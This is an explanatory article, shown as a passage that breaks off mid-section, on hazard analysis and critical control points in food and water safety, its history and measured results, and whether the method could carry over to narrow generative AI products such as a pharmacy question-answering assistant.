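# Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) for narrow generative AI applications

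## HACCP and narrow generative AI applications

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP, pronounced "hassip") is a method for keeping food safe during production. A company examines each step of its process, identifies the steps where it must control a hazard, sets a measurable limit for each, and checks during production that the process stays within those limits. NASA, the US Army and the food company Pillsbury developed the method in the 1960s for astronauts' food. US regulators later required it for canned food, meat, poultry, seafood and juice, and much of Europe adopted it.

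A narrow generative AI application is a product that uses a foundation model for one defined task. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, that other companies build products on, usually through an interface run by its developer. The company that builds the application writes instructions for the model, supplies documents for it to draw on, adds checks, and designs the screen where the result appears, but does not train the model. Examples include a tool that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation and a pharmacy's online assistant for questions about medicines. These products sometimes generate statements with no basis in the source material (unsupported statements, or hallucinations) and sometimes leave out information the reader needs. Some of these errors can hurt people. Whether HACCP would make the products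 safer depends on how closely producing an answer resembles producing food.

### Why testing finished food could not assure safety

The older way to assure safety was to take samples from the end of the line, send them to a laboratory, and hold or destroy the batch if the laboratory found something. The trouble with this is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a share p of the units in a batch carry a pathogen, and the laboratory tests n units and rejects the batch if any of them is positive. One unit comes up clean with probability 1 − p, all n come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of catching the contamination is

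1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management*, Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues (2016) calculate the chance of detecting *Salmonella* in a batch of 100,000 chocolate bars, 1,000 of which are contaminated. Testing five bars gives a 5% chance of detection, and testing 60 gives 45%, so the batch still passes more often than not. A 95% chance of at least one positive result would require 299 samples, according to Food Safety Magazine's *The Missing Element in Microbiological Food Safety Inspection Approaches, Part 1*. If one bar in a thousand is contaminated, the same formula gives roughly 3,000 samples. These figures assume perfect tests and evenly spread contamination, but real contamination often comes in clumps.

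Each test also destroys the unit it examines, and a culture takes time to grow, which is why Zwietering and colleagues call finished product testing "often too little and too late". Testing is still useful because a positive result is informative, although a negative one provides little information. In *Microbiological Testing by Industry of Ready-to-Eat Foods under FDA's Jurisdiction for Pathogens* (2022), a US advisory committee recommends such tests for confirming that a process works and for catching catastrophic failures, but does not regard them as a generally effective way to control safety.

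This weakness became a practical problem with space food. An astronaut who fell ill in flight would endanger the whole mission, so Paul Lachance, who coordinated flight food at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, set strict limits on pathogens. In a 2006 interview quoted in the University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Space program spinoff keeps food supply safe*, Lachance recalled that nobody in the United States had required food with zero pathogens before. Pillsbury had joined the programme as a contractor in 1959, with the microbiologist Howard Bauman as its lead scientist. According to *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009), manufacturers who relied on testing to meet limits like these had to test so much of the food that little remained to eat.

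### From three principles to seven

The solution came from engineering. Early in the Gemini missions, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, Lachance's team tested end products thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another. It had also begun to look for points in the production process where contamination could get in. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office sent all its contractors reliability guidelines, which drew partly on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a military method in which engineers list how each component can fail and what would result. The office intended the guidelines mainly for spacecraft hardware, but it also considered food critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman had to apply them to meals.

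They settled on three principles: analyse the hazards, identify the points in the process where someone can control them, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA also required meticulous records. A temperature record from the process provides evidence about every food cube that went through it without destroying any, while a laboratory test destroys the cube and provides evidence mainly about that one.

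Pillsbury then found glass in its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to infants, and began to apply the system to its ordinary products. The company presented the idea at a national food protection conference in 1971. After several cases of botulism from canned food around then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The course had 11 days of lectures and 10 days in canning plants, and rules for low-acid canned food followed in 1973. Stier and Sperber date the course to September 1972 and think its title was the first published use of the term HACCP. Dowdy's NASA slides, in *From Mercury to the ISS*, date the same title to 1969. The later date fits better because the botulism cases of about 1971 prompted the course.

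The list of principles grew with use. Pillsbury soon added critical limits and corrective actions, though the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Role of Microbiological Criteria* still described the method in its three-part form in 1985. Two bodies then added verification and documentation in 1992 and brought their texts closer together in 1997. One was the US National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods. The other was the hygiene committee of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards programme of two United Nations agencies. The seven principles in force today are:

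1. Conduct a hazard analysis.
2. Determine the critical control points.
3. Establish critical limits.
4. Establish monitoring.
5. Establish corrective actions.
6. Establish verification.
7. Establish records and documentation.

### The Codex definitions

Much of the difficulty in applying HACCP to another field comes from its terms, which have exact meanings. The table paraphrases in plain language the definitions from the Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022).

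| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could harm someone's health |
| Significant hazard | A hazard reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level without control, and whose control is essential given how people will use the food |
| Control measure | Any action that prevents or removes a hazard or reduces it to an acceptable level |
| Critical control point (CCP) | A step at which the company applies a control measure essential to controlling a significant hazard |
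| Critical limit | An observable or measurable criterion at a CCP that separates acceptable food from unacceptable food |
| Monitoring | Planned observations or measurements that show whether a control measure is working |
| Corrective action | What the company does after a deviation: it restores control, sets the affected food aside, decides what to do with it, and tries to prevent a repeat |
| Validation | Obtaining evidence that a control measure, properly applied, can control the hazard |
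| Verification | Checks beyond monitoring that show whether the controls operate as intended |
| Prerequisite programme | General practices, such as cleaning, training and traceability, on which the HACCP plan rests |

In HACCP, a hazard is something in the product, such as a bacterium or a splinter of glass. A broken oven may let a hazard through, but it is not itself a hazard. Some other safety disciplines use the word differently. The US definition requires a reasonable likelihood of causing illness or injury, whereas Codex defines "hazard" more broadly and includes likelihood only in its definition of "significant hazard". The Codex wording is more convenient because a team can list a hazard before debating its importance.

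Validation and verification are easy to mix up. A company validates its cooking step by showing that holding food at a certain temperature for a certain time kills the bacteria. It verifies the step by regularly confirming that its staff and equipment do what the plan requires.

Codex Alimentarius states that HACCP will not be effective without prerequisite programmes. These programmes keep most contamination out, so the HACCP plan can focus on the few steps where a failure could make the food unsafe.

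### One product: frozen cooked beef patties

*HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods, 1997) uses a frozen beef patty, cooked in a factory and reheated by someone else, as an example several times. It sets out five preliminary tasks that come before the seven HACCP principles.

The company first assembles a team from engineering, production, sanitation, quality assurance and microbiology, including some people who work on the line and know how it runs in practice. Outside experts can help, though the committee warns that a plan written entirely by outsiders may contain errors and lack support in the plant. The team then describes the food, including its ingredients, its processing and its frozen distribution. Third, it describes the food's intended use and likely consumers, which matters here because the infections in question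 are worst in children and the elderly.

The fourth task is to draw a flow diagram. The HACCP Alliance (2022) reproduces the one for patties, a column of ten steps: receiving the beef, grinding, mixing, forming, cooking, freezing, boxing, distributing, reheating and serving. The diagram must cover every step under the plant's direct control and may include others, as this one does. For the fifth task, the team walks through the plant and corrects the diagram wherever it does not match the actual process.

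In **hazard analysis (principle 1)**, the team first brainstorms everything that might enter, grow or survive at each step, then judges each candidate by its severity and its likelihood without control. For the patties, the main candidates are two gut bacteria, *Salmonella* and *E. coli* O157:H7. The committee rates *Salmonella* as moderately probable in raw meat and *E. coli* O157:H7 as very improbable, but includes both in the plan because both can kill and undercooked patties have caused outbreaks.

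The team excludes some hazards from the HACCP plan at this stage. In a parallel example, workers bone cooked chicken by hand and may leave *Staphylococcus aureus* on it. The bacterium produces enough toxin to cause illness only when it reaches about a million cells per gram, and the plant's handling and rapid freezing prevent such growth. The team therefore leaves it out of the plan and relies on ordinary hygiene.

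**The critical control point (principle 2)** is cooking. Grinding and mixing can spread bacteria through the meat but cannot kill them, and freezing stops their growth but does not reliably kill them. Reheating might kill them, but it happens in a kitchen the producer does not control. Food technologists call a step like cooking a kill step because it destroys the hazard to a known degree. For harder cases, both Codex and the US committee offer decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about each step.

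**The critical limit (principle 3)** takes more work. The team needs to know how many bacteria the raw patties are likely to contain, how much heat the bacteria can withstand, what affects how a patty heats, and which part of it heats most slowly. In the committee's example, the team concludes that every patty needs the equivalent of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One plant might enforce this by setting limits on the oven's heat and humidity, the belt speed, and the patty's thickness and composition, which determine how hot the patty gets. Another might measure the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven.

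Both plants measure temperature on the line instead of counting bacteria. This works, and a limit such as 155°F is meaningful, only because experiments have shown what fraction of bacteria die when held at a given temperature for a given time. Microbiologists express this in tenfold steps, so a "5D" reduction leaves one bacterium alive out of every 100,000.

**Monitoring (principle 4)** should be continuous where possible, and always fast enough to catch a problem before the product leaves the building. Thermometers and belt-speed gauges work well for this, while microbiological tests are usually too slow. Dairies, for example, judge pasteurised milk by the time and temperature of heating instead of waiting for tests for surviving pathogens. Good monitoring also reveals drift, so an operator who sees the oven cooling can adjust it before any patty misses the limit.

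**Corrective action (principle 5)** begins when monitoring shows that a critical limit has not been met. The plan must state in advance who will find and fix the cause, decide what happens to the affected product, and record what was done, and how they will do it. The interval between readings determines how much food a single fault puts in doubt. A plant that takes hourly readings has to treat every patty cooked since the last good reading as suspect, whereas one that monitors continuously knows which patties it undercooked.

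**Verification (principle 6)** includes validation in the US scheme. For the patties, validation requires scientific support for the time and temperature, plus studies showing that the oven delivers them to each patty. In the committee's sample schedule, quality control staff then check the temperature monitoring about once a shift, a team reviews the records monthly, and independent experts review the whole system yearly. A significant change to the product, process or packaging requires new validation, as does an unexplained failure.

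**Records (principle 7)** include the hazard analysis and the reasons behind it, the plan, the validation evidence and the daily readings. An inspector can use them to judge months of production from an office, whereas a visit would show only one day.

### The parts of a narrow application

A narrow application can have a flow diagram too. Take the pharmacy's assistant, and suppose that it answers customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines from the printed leaflets. Most such products have seven parts, in this order:

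1. **User input.** A customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the cold remedy in their basket. The builder can limit the length of the question or offer a form, but cannot decide what people ask or make them mention that they are pregnant.
2. **Instructions.** The application adds standing text, often called a system prompt, which might tell the model to answer only from the leaflets and to refer questions about infants to a pharmacist. The builder controls every word of it, though not how faithfully the model follows it.
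3. **Retrieved documents.** Software searches a collection of leaflets and attaches the passages that seem relevant. The builder chooses the collection and the search method, while the medicines' manufacturers write the leaflets.
4. **Model call.** The application sends all of this to the foundation model and receives text back. The builder chooses the model and some of its settings. The developer trains it, runs it, and can update or withdraw it. The same input may produce different wording, or a different answer, on different calls.
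5. **Checks.** Ordinary code might compare any dose in the answer with the leaflet, or a second model might judge whether the passages support each sentence. In some products a person reviews the draft. The builder decides which checks to run and what happens when an answer fails one.
6. **Display or action.** The answer appears on the customer's screen. Other applications go further and send an email or place an order. The builder controls this part.
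7. **Human use.** The customer reads the answer, or half of it, and takes the tablets or leaves them. The builder can influence this through wording and layout, and no further.

The builder therefore has firm control over the instructions, the checks and the display, shares control of the documents and the model call with other companies, and has little control over what happens at either end of the process. A patty plant also has little control at either end, since it neither raises the cattle nor reheats the patties, but it owns its oven. The application's text is generated on another company's computers, and under Codex the builder would mark that step on the flow diagram as an outsourced process. The diagram also needs a loop, because in a conversation the application usually sends its earlier answers back to the model with the next question. This is similar to a factory returning leftover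 product to an earlier step, and Codex also calls for such rework to be shown on the diagram.

A more troubling difference is where the hazard comes from. *Salmonella* comes in with the raw meat, and cooking kills it. An unsupported statement may come from a bad leaflet, but the model call can also introduce one when every input is correct. A step that removes the hazard, as cooking does, would then have to come after the model call, among the checks.

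### The argument for carrying HACCP over

The case for using HACCP on these products is an argument from analogy, with three premises and a conclusion.

**Premise 1: HACCP has reduced harm in food.** The wide adoption of HACCP does not show that it has reduced illness and injury. Any reduction is also hard to measure because, as an FDA adviser told NASA, the authorities got better at detecting outbreaks over the same years that industry got better at preventing them.

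**Premise 2: It did so under certain conditions.** The patty line meets five conditions. The hazards are known from decades of outbreaks and laboratory work. The process is stable, so the same oven settings give nearly the same result from day to day. One step, cooking, is decisive because it kills the bacteria. The limit can be measured in degrees and seconds. Monitoring is fast enough to stop bad product from leaving. This list is an inference from examples like this one, and neither Codex nor the US committee presents it as a test. But Stier and Sperber, both firm supporters of HACCP, give some reason to believe it. Customers and regulators wanted the method to work "from farm to table" and to deliver raw meat and fresh produce free of pathogens. They write that it could not, because farms and kitchens have no definitive control comparable to pasteurisation.

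**Premise 3: Narrow applications meet those conditions well enough.** This is plausible only because the applications are narrow. An assistant that answers questions from a few hundred leaflets can go wrong in fewer ways than a general chatbot, and its builder can hope to list most of them. Fast monitoring looks like the easiest condition to meet, since software can examine every answer before anyone sees it. The decisive step looks like the hardest, because a check that misses some unsupported statements is a weaker control than an oven with a known kill rate. Most of the dispute is likely to be about what counts as "well enough", which is a matter of judgement.

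**The conclusion is that HACCP would also help with narrow generative AI applications.** It would have to prevent more harm than the builder could by testing the application before release and sampling its answers afterwards, which amounts to finished product testing. The conclusion could also be partly true. A builder might benefit a good deal from the hazard analysis and the records but find nothing that qualifies as a critical limit. If premise 3 is false, HACCP might still help, but its record in food would give little reason to expect it to.

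## What HACCP has achieved in food and water

Premise 1 is a claim about prevented illness, which few studies have tried to measure. Regulators more often count how many carcasses are contaminated or how many plants follow their HACCP plans. However, a plant can follow its plan without producing cleaner meat, and cleaner meat does not always lead to fewer infections.

### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

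Most of the evidence concerns a US rule for meat and poultry. In January 1993, undercooked hamburgers from a fast-food chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children, according to *Epidemiology of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreaks, United States, 1982–2002*. Three years later the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the agency in the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that inspects meat, issued the rule. FSIS's *HACCP Implementation* describes its four parts. Every plant had to run a HACCP plan and follow written sanitation procedures. Slaughter plants also had to test for generic *E. coli*, a sign that faeces had reached the meat. Slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat had to keep *Salmonella* below a fixed level, called a performance standard, which federal inspectors checked by taking their own samples.

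The rule took effect in stages, starting with sanitation procedures and *E. coli* testing in January 1997. HACCP followed in January 1998 for plants with 500 or more employees and in January 2000 for the smallest plants, those with fewer than ten employees or under $2.5 million in annual sales. This staggered start does not allow a good experiment comparing large plants with smaller ones still waiting for HACCP, because the *Salmonella* standards took effect at the same time as HACCP in each size of plant (Federal Register, 1996). The smaller plants therefore had no matching inspection results during that wait, and no plant had HACCP without the standard.

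The table shows the percentage of samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*. The first-year figures come from FSIS and cover only large plants. The figures for 2000 and 2005 come from *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009). Broilers are young chickens raised for meat.

| Product | Before the rule | First year (1998) | 2000 | 2005 |
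| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broilers | 20.0 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Pigs | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 36.4 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

Contamination fell for all four products in the first year, and in broilers it nearly halved. The improvement lasted after smaller plants joined. AVMA's *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation* (2001) reports 10.2% for broilers and 3.7% for ground beef over 1998–2000. FSIS's samples were not a random selection of national production, and the agency thought HACCP was unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement. The laboratories also changed their test methods over the years, so the trade publication WATTAgNet doubts that later results are comparable with the original 20% for chicken. Results also varied widely between plants under the same rule. In the first year, one large broiler plant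 had no positive samples in its full set, while another had 47%.

### The performance standards and other incentives

The performance standard is the main rival explanation for these gains, and it also helps to explain why the gains in chicken did not last. A broiler plant passed if no more than 12 of the 51 samples in a set were positive. FSIS chose that number so that a plant at the old national average of 20% would pass four times out of five. By the same binomial calculation, a plant at 10% would fail only about once in 800 sets. Once the industry had reached that level, the average plant had little reason to spend money on reducing contamination further. The share of positive broiler samples then rose from 9.1% in 2000 to 16.3% in 2005, although every plant still had to run a HACCP plan.

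FSIS responded by changing the incentive. In 2006 it sorted plants into three performance categories and warned chicken producers that it might publish results, and from March 2008 it named the chicken plants outside the best category. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, by Ollinger and Bovay, followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010, comparing each plant with itself over time and adjusting for factors such as size, recalls and news coverage. The share of positive samples fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after 2005 and by another 3 to 5 points after 2007. The study had no control group, because FSIS inspects all but the smallest plants, so something else that happened in 2006 could explain part of the fall. The HACCP requirement is unlikely to be the explanation, since it was in force throughout.

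Ollinger and Bovay also had data on how well each plant carried out its HACCP tasks. They split the plants by past performance and found no significant relation between how well plants carried out the tasks and their *Salmonella* results in any group. This is weaker evidence against HACCP than it may seem, because plants failed only about 4% of their tasks on average, which left little variation from which to estimate an effect.

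NACMCF (2023), the US advisory committee, similarly reports that *Salmonella* on chicken legs, breasts and wings fell by 75% between 2012 and 2020, and links the fall to new performance standards. HACCP had already been compulsory for more than a decade by 2012. Plants may plausibly have needed HACCP's records and control points to meet the new standards, but then HACCP is a means of reaching a target that someone else has to set.

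Ollinger and Moore used a regression to estimate how much required tasks and managers' voluntary choices each contributed to reducing *Salmonella* in plants. Their data, from 2000, covered plants' test results, their performance of the required tasks, and managers' choices such as buying equipment or signing contracts with demanding customers. Required tasks accounted for about a third of the reduction in positive samples and managers' choices for about two thirds. Nearly half of the managers' share came from contracts in which a major customer offered better terms in return for safer meat. In an earlier article, *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry* (2008), they put the split at 20% for regulation and 80% for private action.

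Neither split isolates HACCP's effect. The required tasks included cleaning rules that were decades old, so HACCP's direct share was probably below a third. But if a manager bought a steam vacuum because the hazard analysis had identified a dirty step, the purchase would appear in the data as a private choice. The model also did not include the performance standards as a separate cause, although they too pushed managers to invest.

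In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) combined data from over 650,000 samples from plants and roughly 100,000 from shops, mostly covering 2000 to 2018. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but unevenly across products and years, and they concluded that the data could not show why.

Few studies of HACCP have a comparison group. *Evaluation of the Containment of Antimicrobial-Resistant Salmonella Species* compares two pig slaughterhouses in northeast Thailand, one with HACCP and one without, using 720 samples from pigs and then from their carcasses. The study's measure of contamination fell by 49% between pig and carcass in the HACCP plant and rose by 14% in the other. The difference is large, but with only one plant of each kind, it could reflect better equipment, better management or cleaner farms. *The Importance of Hazard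 Analysis by Critical Control Point* describes Sweden's much longer record of controlling *Salmonella* in animal feed. In 1984, the Swedish authorities introduced voluntary HACCP-based feed monitoring, made testing of broiler flocks compulsory and stopped compensating farmers for infected birds. Any later fall in infected flocks therefore has at least these three possible causes.

### From cleaner chicken to fewer illnesses

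The best-known estimate of illness prevented comes from Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS, who combined public health data from before and after the rule and estimated that about 190,000 fewer Americans caught *Salmonella* from broilers. Sources differ on the period this figure covers. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) presents it as the total for 1996 to 2000, while the same outlet's *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* presents it as the difference between the annual totals for 1995 and 2000. Ollinger and Bovay also treat it as an annual figure, which is probably correct. Contamination of broiler carcasses fell by 56% over the same period.

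If the estimate of 190,000 a year is roughly correct, the benefit was substantial, since about a million Americans a year now get *Salmonella* from food. But the estimate reflects what happened after the whole rule took effect, including its performance standards, so it cannot show what HACCP would have done alone. Other changes also followed the 1993 outbreak. Restaurants got new federal temperature guidelines for ground beef that year, and better cooking prevents infections even when the meat is contaminated. Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015) also lists upgraded local health codes and a new labelling requirement for meat and poultry.

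The health record after 2000 is disappointing. Williams and Ebel found much smaller improvements in later years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *12 Charts Explore America's Salmonella Problem* (2021) reports that rates of foodborne *Salmonella* illness were virtually unchanged since 2000, and that outbreaks linked to chicken rose between 2000 and 2018 even as contamination fell for some chicken products. For meat and poultry together, *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* finds no increase in the number of *Salmonella* outbreaks from 1998 to 2018, but about 318 more outbreak illnesses a year in the latest period than in the earliest.

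Part of the reason may be how FSIS measures contamination. A sample counts as positive if it contains any amount of any type of *Salmonella*, so a plant can halve its positive samples by removing light contamination with types that seldom make people ill, while leaving most of the danger in place. The Pew Charitable Trusts therefore want the rules to target particular types and to start earlier in the supply chain.

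*History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* gives a more favorable figure, crediting USDA's economists with an estimate that HACCP had cut US foodborne illness by 20%. This looks very much like an assumption that was later reported as a finding. In *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, a survey report on the rule's costs, the USDA Economic Research Service cites a 1997 calculation of $1.9 billion in annual health savings, which assumed that the rule would prevent 20% of the illnesses caused by meat and poultry.

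### Juice and the value of a kill step

Fruit juice is a clearer test of HACCP than raw meat because pasteurisation can make juice safe. The FDA's juice rule required producers to have a HACCP plan that included a treatment proven to kill pathogens. The rule took effect in January 2002 for large businesses, 2003 for medium ones and 2004 for small ones. Businesses that press juice and sell it only directly to consumers were exempt.

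In *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008) reviewed the outbreaks that health departments had reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Outbreaks averaged 2.0 a year in 1995–1998, 2.3 in 1999–2001 and 1.5 in 2002–2005. They concluded that the juice HACCP rule seemed to have had an effect.

The counts are too small to support that conclusion on their own. Fifteen outbreaks in the seven years before the rule equal between eight and nine per four years, and chance would produce six or fewer about a quarter of the time. The later outbreaks were also larger, so reported illnesses rose slightly, from about 118 a year before the rule to about 136 a year after it. However, the authorities began to collect reports more actively in 1998, and the number of reported food outbreaks of all kinds roughly doubled.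 The earliest juice figures are therefore probably too low, and the true fall in outbreaks may have been larger.

The details of the outbreaks are more persuasive than the totals. For 12 of the 15 outbreaks before 2002, investigators knew whether the producer had pasteurised the juice, and in all 12 it had not. None of the six outbreaks after that is known to have started with a production fault at a plant that was meeting the rule. One came from cider that campers had pressed themselves, and the largest, with 213 illnesses, came from an orchard that was exempt because it sold directly to customers. Two came from producers that were covered by the rule but had not met its requirements. In another, children drank pasteurised apple juice that had apparently picked up a chemical in their classroom. The remaining outbreak involved a pasteurised mixed juice in which investigators found a lot of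 yeast but no pathogen.

This is what we would expect if the treatment works and the remaining risk lies with people who skip it, but it doesn't show how much HACCP added to pasteurisation. About 98% of US juice processors pasteurise, so the rule mattered mainly for the few that did not, and simply requiring them to pasteurise might have achieved much of the same effect. In that case, HACCP's contribution would be the monitoring and records that let a producer or inspector confirm that every batch was treated.

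### Seafood and the limits of compliance data

The FDA issued its seafood HACCP rule in 1995 and aimed it mainly at processors. According to the National Academies, processors were easier to identify and control than fishing boats or transport companies, although many of the risks arise outside the processing plant. Most of the processors were small firms, which made the rule harder to introduce and to comply with.

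*Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg et al., 2005) used the FDA's inspection records to model which seafood firms the agency inspected and how firms responded. The threat of inspection made firms more likely to comply, but the effect was statistically significant only for the older sanitation standards, not for HACCP. The FDA had also expected firms that mastered HACCP to become better at sanitation, but they did not, which suggests that the two are separate skills. A HACCP plan depends on prerequisite programmes such as sanitation, and these results give no reason to think that a firm will improve those programmes simply because it has written a plan.

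The FDA based its own evaluation of domestic seafood processors on what inspectors observed during visits. Inspection records can show whether a firm has a HACCP plan and follows it, but not whether fewer people were poisoned by fish, so the seafood programme provides no evidence for or against premise 1.

### Water safety plans as a test of transfer

Water safety plans apply much the same steps as HACCP to drinking water, from the source to the tap. The World Health Organization has recommended them since 2004. Iceland started earlier because a 1995 law classed drinking water as food and required utilities to manage its safety preventively. According to *Icelandic experience with water safety plans*, larger utilities adapted HACCP and smaller ones used a simpler five-step version.

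*Benefits of Water Safety Plans* (Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and colleagues, 2012) compared water quality and illness before and after utilities adopted their plans. Samples contained fewer bacteria and failed the legal standards less often, and people served by a utility with a plan were 14% less likely to become clinical cases of diarrhoea. The illness data came from primary health care centres (*Áhrif gæðakerfa vatnsveitna á lýðheilsu*, an Icelandic paper on the research). This evidence is better in one respect than that from most of the meat studies, because it covers illness as well as contamination.

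The study is still a before-and-after comparison in one small, rich country with excellent groundwater. Most diarrhoea is not caused by tap water, so changes in diet, in circulating viruses or in how readily people visit a doctor could have affected the figures. The regulator also checked the utilities regularly, which may have contributed to the results. The study does suggest that the method can help where no step like cooking kills pathogens, because a utility with clean groundwater gains mostly by keeping contamination out.

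The use of HACCP in water supply is well established, but the evidence that it improved health comes largely from Iceland. String and Lantagne reviewed the evidence on water safety plans in 2016 and concluded that the data on outcomes and impact remained weak. Many utilities have written plans, but few researchers have measured the effects on water quality or on the health of the people who drink the water.

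### What it cost, and who paid

FSIS had expected the meat and poultry rule to cost $1 billion to $1.2 billion over 20 years. The USDA Economic Research Service surveyed the plants and estimated $570 million in fixed costs plus $380 million a year. FSIS had counted mainly planning, record-keeping and testing, and had left out most of the workers and equipment that plants had to add to comply. Ollinger and Mueller (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, estimated that sanitation and process control under the rule raised wholesale meat and poultry prices by only about 1%.

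The burden was much heavier for small plants. The average cost of slaughtering beef and poultry rose by about a third of a cent per pound, but the survey report forecast that prices for specialised products such as cut-to-order beef would rise by as much as 2 or 3 cents. A small plant often makes many products in short runs, and each may need its own plan, records and monitoring points. According to the report, short runs "may never reach a steady-state condition", in which case monitoring is less useful even though it costs more per pound. The owner of a plant with three workers also depends less on records than the head of a large plant, because the owner can watch the work directly.

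In every industry except poultry slaughter, more plant operators credited the sanitation procedures with reducing pathogens than any other part of the rule, and very few found those procedures the most expensive part. Many said HACCP plans helped, but far more named them as the most expensive requirement. Of the 43 operators who sent written comments, about 60% thought the paperwork outweighed the benefits, although a large majority accepted that the plans and tasks were necessary. People who write comments are more likely to be annoyed, so the 60% is probably too high for the industry as a whole.

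*The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) reached a similar result from the same kind of survey data. The rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. Outside chicken slaughter, government-prescribed tasks cost 160% to 500% more than letting plants choose how to meet a standard.

### The conditions that the successes share

The evidence supports a weaker form of Premise 1. Packages of measures that included HACCP cut measured contamination in meat and poultry, and they probably cut illness from chicken for a few years around 2000. In Iceland, a method derived from HACCP coincided with a measured fall in illness. No study cleanly separates the effect of HACCP from the effects of other changes that accompanied it.

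The five conditions inferred from the patty line receive uneven support from these cases, and the cases point to a sixth.

1. The hazard was known. Every programme with a measured improvement dealt with contamination that laboratories could already detect and that had a familiar route into the product.
2. The process was stable. The support here is indirect and comes from small plants with short runs, where HACCP cost more and probably achieved less.
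3. A decisive control step existed. Juice is the best example. Raw beef and Icelandic water improved without one, so partial controls can also help, but in raw chicken the early gains partly reversed.
4. The critical limit was measurable. The successful programmes all had measurable limits somewhere in the process, so there is no contrast to show how much this mattered.
5. Monitoring was fast enough to act on. The same difficulty applies, because no study compared fast monitoring with slow.
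6. Someone outside the plant measured the result and could make a bad one costly. Inspectors, large customers and the threat of publicity all played this part in US meat and poultry, and a regulator played it for Icelandic water.

The sixth condition does not fit easily with the usual account of HACCP, because FSIS's *Salmonella* programme is a form of finished product testing, the approach that HACCP was supposed to replace. But when such tests are repeated over months, a regulator or a customer can use them to identify which plants are doing badly. The clearest improvements in chicken after 2000 came when FSIS used the results in this way.

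## How HACCP has failed and been reformed

A company can write a HACCP plan, follow it carefully and still make people ill. Outbreak investigations point to four ways this happens: the team leaves an important hazard out of the plan, bacteria reach the food after the last CCP, no step in the process can kill them, or the company keeps tidy records of a process that is out of control.

### Hazards left out of the plan

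If the team wrongly leaves a hazard to ordinary hygiene, the hazard gets no critical limit, so the team will not discover its mistake from the daily readings.

The US advisory committee's HACCP plan for beef patties covered *E. coli* O157:H7, but many plants relied on sanitation procedures and other prerequisite programmes to control it, and outbreaks and recalls followed. In October 2002 FSIS ordered every plant that made raw beef products to reconsider, using new data, whether the bacterium was reasonably likely to occur. FSIS thought it likely at every stage of handling raw beef. Plants that agreed had to ensure that they or their suppliers had a CCP for it.

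A change in the process can also turn a minor hazard into a serious one. Some plants tenderise steaks with blades or needles, which can push bacteria from the surface into the middle, where a rare steak stays too cool to kill them. After three outbreaks, FSIS told producers in *HACCP Plan Reassessment for Mechanically Tenderized Beef Products* (2005) to consider those outbreaks at their next annual review.

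Some of these misjudgements come from ignorance. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Beyond HACCP* (2002), a team considers only the problems its members have met, and some teams have nobody who knows all the hazards of the product. Smaller companies often hand the whole task to one employee or a consultant. Other misjudgements suit the company, which has a reason to want few CCPs because each one brings monitoring, records and the risk of a documented deviation. The article describes plants that class many critical operations as prerequisites and keep only the metal detector, which monitors itself, as a CCP. Their plans have no critical limit for cooling cooked food quickly or for cleaning the slicer that touches it. The article is one expert's account and does not estimate how common this is.

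Inspectors may struggle to notice when a plant's analysis omits a hazard. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarised the meat rule in 2002 as requiring a plant to identify every hazard reasonably likely to occur and to hold valid scientific evidence for its decisions. An inspector can easily see a gap in a temperature log, but noticing a missing hazard takes knowledge of microbiology and of the particular process.

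### Contamination after the last CCP: Boar's Head

Cooking kills *Listeria monocytogenes* but doesn't protect deli meat from later contamination. The meat cools and is often peeled or split before packing, and most customers eat it cold. *Listeria* can thrive in a refrigerated meat plant because it grows at temperatures as low as 1°C and persists in damp cracks and on dirty equipment.

In 2024, *Listeria* in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people in 19 states. Ten died, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), and half of those infected were 78 or older. US plants can choose among three ways to control *Listeria* on meat exposed after cooking. Under Alternative 1, the plant treats the cooked product to kill the bacteria and also uses an ingredient or process that slows their growth. Alternative 2 requires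 only one of these measures. Alternative 3, which the Jarratt plant used, relies on sanitation alone.

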